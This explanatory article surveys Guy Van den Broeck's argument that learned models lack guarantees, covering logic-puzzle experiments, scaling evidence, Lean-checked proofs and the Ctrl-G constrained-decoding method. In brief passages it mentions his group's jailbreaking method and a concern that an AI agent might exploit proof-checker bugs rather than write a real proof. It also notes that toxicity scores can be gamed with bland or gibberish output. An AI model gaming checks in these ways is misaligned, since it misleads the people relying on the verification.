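# Guy Van den Broeck on what statistical learning cannot guarantee about AI reliability

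## What Van den Broeck says about learning, reasoning and reliability

Guy Van den Broeck is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he directs the Statistical and Relational Artificial Intelligence lab (StarAI). His research combines machine learning with the older, logic-based branch of AI, and his interests include probabilistic databases and probabilistic programming. He earned his doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium in 2013, according to his UCLA Samueli faculty profile, *Guy Van den Broeck*. In 2019 he received the Computers and Thought Award from IJCAI, a large international AI conference. In his talks he has argued that systems that learn from examples get many problems right, while algorithms that reason by rule get all of theirs right, and that language models would do better with such algorithms built in.

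A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The weather is", for example, the model might give "warm" a probability of 0.2 and "cold" 0.15, so either word could come next. The probabilities come from statistical learning, in which developers fit the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, to examples so that it predicts well on similar examples. A model that "reasons" usually writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and it draws the tokens of those steps in the same way.

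Deductive reasoning starts from facts and rules and derives only what must be true if they are true. Van den Broeck (2023), in *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, used a family puzzle to contrast this with how a language model answers. Justin is Kristin's son, and Carol is Kristin's mother, so Carol is Justin's mother's mother. Given the rule that a person's mother's mother is their grandmother, Carol must be Justin's grandmother. A language model may well give the same answer, but Van den Broeck put only a question mark between the model's input and its answer, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the model followed the rules.

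A guarantee is a proved statement that every output of a system has a stated property, while a success rate is only measured on a sample. If a model answers 99 percent of test questions correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 37 percent chance of answering 100 questions in a row without a mistake. Even the 99 percent holds only for questions like those in the test.

The same 2023 slides contain a small example of each. An image classifier should follow the rule that anything it labels a dog must also be labeled an animal. Semantic loss, a technique from Van den Broeck's group, adds a penalty during training equal to −log p, where p is the probability that the network's output obeys the rule. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls, so training makes violations rarer. A later technique, the semantic probabilistic layer, builds the rule into the network itself,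 which makes violations impossible. Van den Broeck introduced that layer by asking how to give a "100% guarantee". The layer guarantees only that the output obeys the rule, so the network can still label a cat a dog as long as it also labels the cat an animal.

### Two traditions, both at fault

In *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*, a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, Van den Broeck (2025) condensed his comparison of symbolic AI and the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, into a single slide.

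| | Symbolic AI | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Deductive algorithms, logical and probabilistic | Inductive reasoning from data, chains of thought |
| Correctness | Correct on all problems | Correct on many problems |
| Scope | Limited | Unlimited |
| Computation | Intractable | Tractable |

A deductive algorithm is "correct on all problems" in the sense that its conclusions always follow from its premises. If someone gives it a false fact, it can validly derive false conclusions. It also works only on problems that someone has already expressed as facts and rules, which is one way to understand "limited scope".

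The last row concerns computing time. A problem is tractable if the time to solve it grows only polynomially with its size, and many exact reasoning problems are not known to be tractable. Van den Broeck (2019) illustrated this with a deck of cards in his award lecture, *Computers and Thought*. The probability that the first card is a heart is one in four. Yet a standard inference algorithm that treats the deck as a network of 52 interdependent cards builds a table with 52 to the power of 52 rows, roughly a 1 followed by 89 zeros. An algorithm that exploits the symmetry of the cards doesn't need this table, and much of his early work went into finding out when such shortcuts exist. He reported one for all models whose logical sentences use at most two variables, and a hardness result for some models with three.

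Van den Broeck classes transformers as tractable on the slide because writing an answer takes little computation. In the same talk, he calls language models intractable for a different task, computing an exact probability over everything the model might go on to write. Looking just 20 tokens ahead, he points out, already means considering more sentences than there are atoms in the universe. In *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Van den Broeck (2024) gave a simpler example, the probability that a model will end its sentence with the word "UCLA", which sounds trivial but is hard to compute exactly.

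Van den Broeck criticized both camps before the language-model boom. In the 2019 lecture he called both pure logic and pure learning "brittle". He said logic copes badly with noise, uncertainty and incomplete knowledge. He listed many more problems for learning, including bias, adversarial attacks, shifts between training data and real data, difficult verification, and "general robustness and safety". He also showed the audience a passage, dated 2019, about the rivalry between deep learning and knowledge representation. He then showed the original, which Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had published in 1963 about "neural cybernetics" and "cognitive model builders". He called the choice between logic and learning a false dilemma.

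In his 2025 slides, Van den Broeck summarizes his remedy for the reasoning algorithms as "Learn at scale, be tractable". In an earlier version, in *Reasoning about Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2025), he specifies that one should learn "the knowledge" at scale. Researchers in symbolic AI traditionally wrote their knowledge down by hand. He thinks a model should instead learn it from data, as neural networks do, while keeping a form that lets a computer answer exact questions in reasonable time. This is a version of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical or probabilistic reasoning algorithms.

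Van den Broeck recommends the probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution. Part of his reason is a theorem he proved with Oliver Broadrick, Sanyam Agarwal and Markus Bläser in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025). A marginal probability is found by summing over everything left unspecified, such as all the possible endings of a sentence. They proved that, under some technical conditions, if any polynomial-time algorithm computes the marginals of a class of distributions, then circuits of polynomial size exist for that class too. Anyone who wants fast, exact reasoning of this kind therefore loses little by considering only circuits. The theorem does not settle whether a circuit small enough to be practical can closely imitate a large language model, which is an empirical question.

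### From a doubt about learning to a case for algorithms

Van den Broeck sometimes began with a question instead of this contrast. His 2022 workshop talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS was titled *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?* (Van den Broeck, 2022), and he took up the same question in talks the following year. In the abstract for a May 2023 seminar with the same title, he described a common expectation that AI would move from powering chatbots to providing mental health services, and from advertising to deciding who gets bail (Van den Broeck, 2023). Behind this "bullish perspective" he saw an assumption that "AI will naturally learn to reason from data", and he proposed to examine it.

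The examination relied on an experiment with logic puzzles. A language model scored almost perfectly on puzzles like those it had trained on, then failed on others from the same problem space. Van den Broeck concluded that learning to reason differs from learning to do well on benchmarks, and he advised, "Be careful deploying AI in applications where this difference matters."

In 2024 the talk's title became *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, but the puzzle experiment still opened it that December (Van den Broeck, 2024). By March 2025 the two-column contrast had replaced the experiment in the slides, and Van den Broeck now opened by asking whether deductive algorithms "still have a purpose in the age of transformers".

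In *Symbolic Reasoning about Large Language Models*, his keynote at an ICLR workshop that year, Van den Broeck (2025) observed that most people now take "reasoning" to mean a language model producing a chain of thought. In AI, the word historically meant running symbolic algorithms that derive definite answers from knowledge. He claimed that building such algorithms into language models gives state-of-the-art results in controllable text generation and alignment. His April 2026 keynote at TACAS, a conference on formal methods, was titled *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*. It repeated the argument nearly word for word and added robot planning and mathematical reasoning to the areas where he claimed state-of-the-art results.

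In 2023, Van den Broeck made a claim about what models fail to learn from data, and a model that reasoned soundly on every kind of puzzle would be strong evidence against it. Since 2025, he has argued instead that exact algorithms are useful. That argument could hold even if such a model existed, because a proof that an output meets a requirement is of some use however good the model is, though it is less useful when there are fewer errors to prevent.

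### The interview of April 2026

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software does what its specification requires. Van den Broeck has worked mostly outside that field, and he called himself "a bit of an outsider" when Elizabeth Polgreen interviewed him for ETAPS, the group of conferences to which TACAS belongs. In *The Weather in Australia Is Beautiful, the Kangaroos Are TACAS*, Polgreen (2026) introduced him by remarking that language models, for all their abilities, "offer no guarantees of correctness". This is Polgreen's summary, not a quotation from him. It is consistent with "correct on many problems", but his quoted answers address the more specific problem of making a model's output meet a formal requirement.

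Van den Broeck described three ways to get good outputs from a model. Silicon Valley spends billions of dollars on training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make correct outputs more likely. Another way is to generate a thousand outputs and keep the best. His group instead computes, at each token, how likely each choice is to lead to a good result, and shifts the model's probabilities accordingly.

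Polgreen asked how this differs from constrained decoding, which means forcing a model's output to satisfy an exact constraint. Van den Broeck replied that constrained decoding is a hard problem and "in my view, still unsolved". The usual tools only block tokens that would break the constraint. When asked for a sentence that ends with the word "TACAS", they produce something like the one in the interview's title. That sentence satisfies the constraint, but he objects that it makes no sense, so "unsolved" here refers to satisfying a constraint and writing well at the same time.

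He was more guarded about the business of AI. He said he disliked making predictions, then predicted that large companies would probably adopt techniques like his, since they already do constrained generation in the mainstream way. He said "some people" think scaling may be hitting a wall. His own view was that only two or three players can win the game of scale and that "everyone else has to be more clever". His example was a project on code for robots, in which his group took an open model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and doubled its accuracy on planning tasks. That result is hard to judge without the starting accuracy, since going from 10 to 20 percent and going from 45 to 90 percent are both doublings. The StarAI lab still works on robot planning, and its 2026 publications include *Meta-Ctrl*, a paper on "guaranteed plan generation".

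He advised the formal-methods audience to keep the logic simple and gave house prices as an example. If everything else is equal, a bigger house should cost more. Models trained only on sales data could still put a lower price on the larger of two otherwise identical houses. When developers enforce the rule, he said, "accuracy goes up". He gave no numbers, but this is plausible because the rule excludes predictions known to be wrong, even when noisy data would support them. As in the dog and animal example, the guarantee covers a relation between outputs, so any single price may still be far off. He suggested that once people have seen what a little logic can do, formal-methods researchers can "spoon-feed" them more.

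### Alignment, safety and regulation

Van den Broeck (2025) added a new question to his talks in May 2025, in *Symbolic Control and Alignment by Reasoning about Large Language Models*. He asked whether reasoning algorithms can "provide a path to language model alignment, safety", where alignment means the effort to make a model behave as people intend. He asked it again in Pennsylvania that September. In both talks, his concluding slides answer only his other two questions, whether deductive algorithms still have a purpose (yes) and where they went wrong.

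The work Van den Broeck did present under the heading is mostly about steering a model away from toxic text. Other examples make a model write in the voice of a fictional character or restrict a decision-making system to safe actions. Unlike the earlier examples, toxicity has no exact test. In the May slides he calls it a "soft" attribute, which a trained classifier can only estimate, so he cannot offer the kind of guarantee he had in the dog-and-animal example. In September he also warned that a model can score well on toxicity by repeating one bland response or by writing gibberish. The same talk included his group's method for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse.

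In the talks, slides and interview answers discussed here, Van den Broeck does not comment on catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate it. His 2023 advice to be careful about deployment comes closest, but it concerns applications where doing well on benchmarks is no substitute for reasoning. Inferring his position on either subject from that advice would be guesswork.

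## Whether training on data teaches a model to reason

The logic-puzzle experiment in Van den Broeck's talks comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li et al., 2022), a paper he wrote with four colleagues at UCLA. They trained the language model BERT to answer simple logic questions. BERT is a transformer, but it reads the whole puzzle at once and gives a single true-or-false answer instead of writing text token by token. The model is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is dated.

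### The SimpleLogic puzzles

The researchers made their collection of puzzles, SimpleLogic, as easy as they could. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a further statement follows from them. The statements all have the form "Alice is happy", with adjectives from a fixed list of 150 whose meanings do not affect the answer. Every rule is a definite clause with one to three conditions and a single conclusion, as in "if A and B, then C". Puzzles with unrestricted rules can be very hard to solve, but a simple algorithm quickly solves those with definite clauses. Each puzzle contains between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules. In his 2023 slides, Van den Broeck put the number of possible puzzles at about 10 to the power of 360.

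The simple algorithm is forward chaining. It starts with the facts, applies every rule whose conditions it has already proved, adds the conclusions to its list, and repeats until nothing new appears. One example in the paper has the facts B and C and three rules:

- A and B give D.
- B gives E.
- B and C give F.

In the first round, B gives E, and B and C together give F. The rule for D also needs A, but A isn't a fact and no rule leads to it. A second round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The correct answer is "true" for E and F and "false" for D, where "false" means only that D doesn't follow. The depth of a true statement is the number of successive steps in its shallowest proof, so B has depth 0 and E has depth 1. SimpleLogic goes up to depth 6.

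Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT has enough capacity to run this algorithm. BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers that each work on the output of the layer below. They set the parameters by hand so that the first layer sorts the text into facts and rules and almost every later layer performs one round of forward chaining. A model with n layers can then solve every SimpleLogic puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps. The standard BERT has 12 layers, enough for 10 steps, and the version they built made no mistakes. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

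Drawing BERT's training puzzles uniformly from all possible puzzles doesn't work well, because over 99.99 percent have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They instead used two other methods, each able to produce any puzzle in the collection. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random and then computes the answers. The label-first method assigns true or false to each statement at random and then picks facts and rules that fit. For each method they generated 560,000 puzzles, spread evenly over the seven depths, and split them into training and test sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

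| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first, slightly changed | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

BERT was nearly perfect when the test puzzles came from the same method as the training puzzles. When they came from the other method, it did little better than chance at some depths. Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem. When the researchers adjusted the label-first method so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2 percent. The same rules of logic apply to all these puzzles, so a model that had learned them should have done equally well on every test.

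### Statistical features

According to Zhang and colleagues, BERT succeeds on one kind of puzzle and fails on another because it learned statistical features, surface properties of a puzzle that correlate with the answer without determining it. Their main example is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a new proof possible but can never undo an existing one, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. The answer was "true" for 49.9 percent of the rule-first puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80, so a model could score well on the 80-rule puzzles just by counting rules.

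The number of facts correlates in the same direction, and the average number of conditions per rule correlates in the opposite direction, since a rule with three conditions is harder to apply than a rule with one. These correlations exist in puzzles from either method, but their strength differs, so a model that relies on them loses accuracy when the method changes.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing one feature. They discarded rule-first puzzles until "true" and "false" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the original rule-first model scored 88.3 percent on the balanced puzzles, down from 95.5. A model trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1 percent on label-first puzzles, up from the original model's 57.3. This is good evidence that BERT had been using the number of rules and that doing so lowered its accuracy on label-first puzzles.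 But the new model still scored 97.0 percent on ordinary rule-first puzzles, so most of the gap between the two kinds of puzzles remained. Zhang and colleagues attributed the rest to other features, which they did not remove.

The number of puzzles that must be generated grows quickly as more features are removed together. Of the rule-first puzzles with exactly 15 facts, about 91 percent have the answer "true" and 9 percent "false". Building a set of the same size in which half the answers are "false" requires generating about 0.5/0.09, or roughly 5.5, times as many puzzles and discarding most of them. If the average rule length must also fall in a certain narrow range, 97.5 percent of the answers are "true" and the factor rises to 20. If there must also be exactly 58 rules, it rises to 55.6. These figures are minimums because each covers only one combination of values.

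That calculation applies to filtering random puzzles, but researchers can also design training problems deliberately. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022), a separate study, tested whether models could detect contradictions among sentences such as "All p are q" and "Some p are not s". Models trained on randomly generated problems did best on chains of one particular length and worse on others, much as BERT did. But when the researchers constructed the problems themselves, a model trained on chains of two to six sentences did just as well on chains of up to ten. Zhang and colleagues wrote that a model trained on data "always tends to learn statistical patterns". The later result doesn't rule that out, but it suggests that well-chosen data can greatly reduce the problem.

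### Models that write out their steps

BERT had to reach its answer in a single pass through 12 layers. Today's reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and each token becomes input for another pass, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. Given the example above, such a model could write "B gives E" and use that in its next step.

The paper's experiments use only BERT, but Zhang and colleagues argued that their conclusion extends to other neural models. The features are in the puzzles, so any model trained on the puzzles could use them, but it doesn't follow that every model will. Van den Broeck addressed size in his 2023 slides: "Do bigger transformers solve this problem? No, already 99% accurate…" He didn't explain his reasoning there, but he may have meant that training works by correcting errors, so a model that makes almost none on its training puzzles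 has little left to correct, however large it is. That is a reasonable point about size, but it doesn't cover a change in how the model arrives at its answers.

Later experiments with other puzzles gave mixed results. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025), by Farajtabar and other researchers at Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. The ordinary models did better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain point the accuracy of both collapsed. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The logic of each puzzle stayed the same as it got harder, so the failure resembles BERT's, even though the reasoning models wrote out their steps.

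*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) reports the opposite result on an artificial task in which a model must follow a chain of links. The researchers trained a transformer with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely, and rewarded only the final answer. The trained transformer solved every test problem, including ones more complex than any in its training data, by following the chain link by link. The researchers' theory requires the training data to include some simpler problems. The task is much narrower than SimpleLogic, but training on data alone clearly produced a correct general procedure for it.

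Neither experiment covers the strongest models of late 2026. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* discussed the Apple result alongside gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model had solved in a single attempt, but still described the science as "far from settled".

### The case for scaling

Proponents of scaling expect models to become more reliable as developers make them larger, train them on more reasoning problems and give them more computing time per answer. The strongest evidence for this view so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes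 his announcement, which says he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. Only a few months earlier, Anthropic had reported a different result in the same area and acknowledged that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote in a post that the methods behind the proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This alarms Yudkowsky, who agrees with the optimists about what models will be able to do but does not share their hopes for how it will turn out. The qualifier "definitely test" matters because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt automatically, as it can in mathematics and coding.

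In December 2024, Van den Broeck added a line to his slides saying that reasoning might emerge from training for "99% of predictable human behavior", but "We won't invent jazz or calculus that way". The Riemann proof contains new mathematical ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about calculus. However, the model did not work alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account of Alpöge guiding Claude through months of repeated attempts.

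METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a more systematic measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, although the newer figure comes from a harder set of tasks.

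Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. With a time horizon of one hour, it completes a one-hour task 50 percent of the time. With a time horizon of 27 hours, it completes the same task about 97 percent of the time, a large gain that supports the optimists. But even this model reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less, and it never reaches 100 percent on any task. Real failures don't follow such a neat pattern, so these numbers only illustrate how a longer time horizon affects reliability.

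The gains are also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and neither task has an automatic check.

AI progress has not stalled since April 2026, when Van den Broeck told Polgreen that some people saw scaling hitting a wall and that GPT-5 was "perhaps a bit of a disappointment". A month earlier, Belle and Marcus (2026) had argued in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* against the idea that "scaling is all you need". In November, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice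 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no strong diminishing returns. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for these findings.

The evidence of 2026 makes it hard to maintain that training never produces reasoning, at least where answers can be checked. But that evidence doesn't assure us that any particular answer is right, and Claude's usual accuracy was not why mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof.

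### Letting a model propose and a program check

They accepted it because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day after its release, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

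- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

In this approach, called generate-and-check, a learned model proposes answers and an exact program accepts or rejects them. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is right, however unreliable the model is. A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand independent attempts needs a thousand attempts on average, but the proof that passes is as certain as one found on the first attempt. Checking is also much faster than searching. One independent program checked the entire Riemann proof in under half an hour, according to the log Sutherland (2026) published in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release.

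AI companies used the same approach for other theorems in 2026. Anthropic's team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. The only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results written in Lean.

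A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how researchers found a cluster of bugs in Lean's own checker and others during 2026, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked. His response was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof, assuming standard set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

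People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intend, since Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Checking a proof also doesn't explain it. Alpöge released no conventional paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Generate-and-check doesn't guarantee that the model will find an answer, and it can't be used for tasks that have no exact test, such as METR's judgment tasks.

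In the interview, Van den Broeck, whose group steers a model while it writes, dismissed picking the best of many finished outputs as "brute force". That criticism is fair when acceptable outputs are rare. If a model would end a sentence with a required word only once in ten thousand attempts, generating and checking drafts takes about ten thousand of them, while steering the model from the first word may take only one. Drafts that pass a check, however, keep the model's relative probabilities exactly, which steering can only approximate.

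Steering also requires estimating, at every token, how likely the finished text is to meet the requirement. When the requirement is a particular word, a computer can work this out quickly with a simplified model of the text. But for a mathematical proof, estimating whether a half-written attempt will succeed can be about as hard as finding the proof.

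## How a language model can be made to satisfy a constraint

A constraint is a requirement that a program can check exactly. For example, a sentence might have to contain "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order. Van den Broeck compared several models on this task in his September 2025 slides. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model released that April, put "dog" before "caught". Ctrl-G, a method he published with four co-authors in 2024, produced "A frisbee is caught by a dog."

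*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes Ctrl-G, which leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and adjusts only the probabilities of the next token. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced Ctrl-G's predecessor, GeLaTo, which worked similarly but could only require that certain keywords appear.

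### Reweighting the next token

Ctrl-G starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information:

p(next token | constraint, prefix) ∝ p(next token | prefix) × p(constraint | next token, prefix)

The prefix is the text so far, the vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The language model supplies p(next token | prefix). The other factor, which can be called the lookahead, is the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if the model chooses this token. Multiplying the two factors for every token and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the new probabilities.

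Van den Broeck's example is a text that begins "It's a pain" and must not turn toxic. The model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 as the next word and "to" a probability of 0.1. The text has a 0.1 chance of ending up non-toxic if it continues with "in" and a 0.8 chance if it continues with "to". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of a non-toxic ending gives 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to". If the choice is only between these two words, this reweighting raises the probability of "to" from 25 percent to about 73 percent. The numbers are illustrative. A real system needs a classifier to estimate the chances of a non-toxic ending, as in *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025).

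The lookahead is the hard part to compute because it is a sum over every continuation that satisfies the constraint, and even 20 tokens ahead there are far too many to list. There is no general shortcut for a transformer, since each token's probability can depend on every token before it.

### A simpler model and an automaton

Ctrl-G therefore computes the lookahead with a different model, a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves through a sequence of hidden states and produces one token at each step. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each token depends only on the state that produces it. If two texts have led to the same hidden state, the HMM assigns the same probabilities to what follows, so Ctrl-G can compute those probabilities once and reuse them.

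Zhang and colleagues built the HMM by drawing 5 million texts from the language model and fitting the HMM to them, a process called distillation. The HMM had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. About 1.07 billion of these (32,768 squared) are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The HMM writes much worse than the language model, but Ctrl-G uses it only for the lookahead. Van den Broeck calls the HMM a "digital twin" of the language model and labels the substitution "Abusing Bayes rule", because the two factors now come from different models. The same HMM works for every constraint, so changing the constraint requires no new training.

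The constraint itself takes the form of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a text token by token and accepts or rejects it. The paper's example accepts any text that contains "gets cold". If each word is one token, three states are enough:

| Current state | Reads "gets" | Reads "cold" | Reads anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: start | B | A | A |
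| B: has just read "gets" | B | C | A |
| C: has read "gets cold" (accept) | C | C | C |

For "The weather gets cold in the winter", the DFA stays in A for the first two words, moves to B at "gets" and to C at "cold", and remains there. Standard algorithms combine DFAs, so a user can require one phrase and forbid another, or limit the number of words.

Ctrl-G then works backward from the end of the text. Let W(t, z, s) be the probability that the DFA will accept the finished text if, after t tokens, the HMM is in hidden state z and the DFA is in state s. At the maximum length, n tokens, W is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For every earlier position:

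W(t, z, s) = Σ over z′ of p(z′ | z) × Σ over x of p(x | z′) × W(t + 1, z′, s′)

Here z′ is a possible next hidden state, x is a possible next token, and s′ is the state the DFA enters when it reads x in state s. A toy HMM with a single hidden state makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose it gives "gets" a probability of 0.1 and "cold" a probability of 0.2 at every position. The chances of acceptance are then:

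| Tokens left | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.236 | 1 |

With two tokens left, the only way to succeed from A is to write "gets cold", which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. From B, the text can continue with "cold" immediately (0.2) or with "gets cold" (0.02), for a total of 0.22. Each row depends only on the row above it.

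Suppose the DFA is in A with three tokens left, and the language model gives "is" a probability of 0.4 and "gets" 0.05. Choosing "is" leaves the DFA in A with two tokens left, where the chance of success is 0.02. Choosing "gets" moves it to B, where the chance is 0.22. Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of success gives 0.008 for "is" and 0.011 for "gets", so "gets" is now the likelier word, although the language model alone made "is" eight times as likely.

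With the full HMM, the table has an entry for every combination of hidden state and DFA state. Ctrl-G runs the HMM over the prefix to find how probable each hidden state is, then averages the entries using those probabilities as weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that the time needed to generate a text this way grows at most in proportion to nmh², where n is the maximum number of tokens, m is the number of edges in the DFA and h is the number of hidden states. An edge is a possible move from a DFA state to another state or back to itself, and the "gets cold" machine has six. With that machine and a text of 32 tokens, nmh² is about 200 billion, which is routine for a graphics processor. The running time becomes a problem when a constraint needs a very large automaton.

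### Why the constraint always holds

In the toy example, suppose the DFA is still in state A with two tokens left. Any next word except "gets" leaves zero chance of success, so the product is zero however probable the word is under the language model. Ctrl-G must therefore generate "gets" and then "cold".

The general proof has the same form. If a prefix still has an acceptable ending, at least one next token keeps an acceptable ending possible, and Ctrl-G samples only from such tokens. After the last token, the lookahead is either 1 or 0, so a token that leaves the DFA in a rejecting state has probability 0. This holds even if the HMM is inaccurate. A poor HMM assigns the wrong probabilities to acceptable endings, which can make the text clumsy, but unacceptable endings still add nothing to the sum.

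The proof requires the text to have a maximum length. The HMM and the language model must also leave at least one text within that length that satisfies the constraint and has a probability above zero. The DFA must express what the user meant, since a DFA with a misspelled keyword would guarantee that the misspelling appears in the text.

### Masking

The usual method of constrained decoding, masking, only blocks tokens that would break the constraint. In his interview with Polgreen, Van den Broeck compared this to "slamming on the brakes just before driving off a cliff". In his "TACAS" example, almost any opening can still lead to the required last word, so masking changes nothing until the end. Ctrl-G favors openings that tend to lead to that word, provided the HMM has learned which ones do.

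Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference when they asked for a sentence ending "in the park". Guidance, a masking tool, attached the phrase to a garbled fragment about a silhouette. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Masking is a special case of Ctrl-G in which every lookahead above zero counts as 1.

Masking can also produce output that violates the constraint. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), including Van den Broeck, point out that the usual tools, such as the one in OpenAI's programming interface, check only whether an acceptable ending of any length exists. A model writing JSON, a common data format that uses nested braces, can therefore keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. The researchers tested this on 1,000 tasks in which a model had to write a request to another program,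 such as a weather service, in at most 128 tokens. With ordinary masking, about 95 percent of the JSON outputs were valid. A stricter mask, which also checks whether an acceptable ending fits in the remaining tokens, raised this to 100 percent.

The stricter mask needs no HMM and made generation only 10 percent slower than with no constraint. Adding an HMM made it 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the HMM's size. In the JSON test, with 16 drafts developed in parallel, the model produced the right request 71.6 percent of the time with the largest HMM, compared with 69.7 percent with ordinary masking. The automaton alone guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint. The HMM improves what the model writes within that constraint, but for rigid formats the improvement may not justify the slower generation.

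### Editing stories and solving sums

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on 800 story passages, using it to steer TULU2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to continue half of the stories and fill a gap in the middle of the others. Most tasks also required up to three given phrases, a length within a set range, or both. Three paid raters, who did not know the constraints, scored each result from 1 to 5 for fluency and sense. In the table, "acceptable" means a text met its constraints and scored above 3.

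| | TULU2 alone | GPT-4 | TULU2 with Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation: quality | 3.83 | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Continuation: constraints met | 23% | 57% | 100% |
| Continuation: acceptable | 21% | 56% | 92% |
| Insertion: quality | 2.71 | 3.44 | 3.67 |
| Insertion: constraints met | 12% | 36% | 100% |
| Insertion: acceptable | 6% | 24% | 79% |

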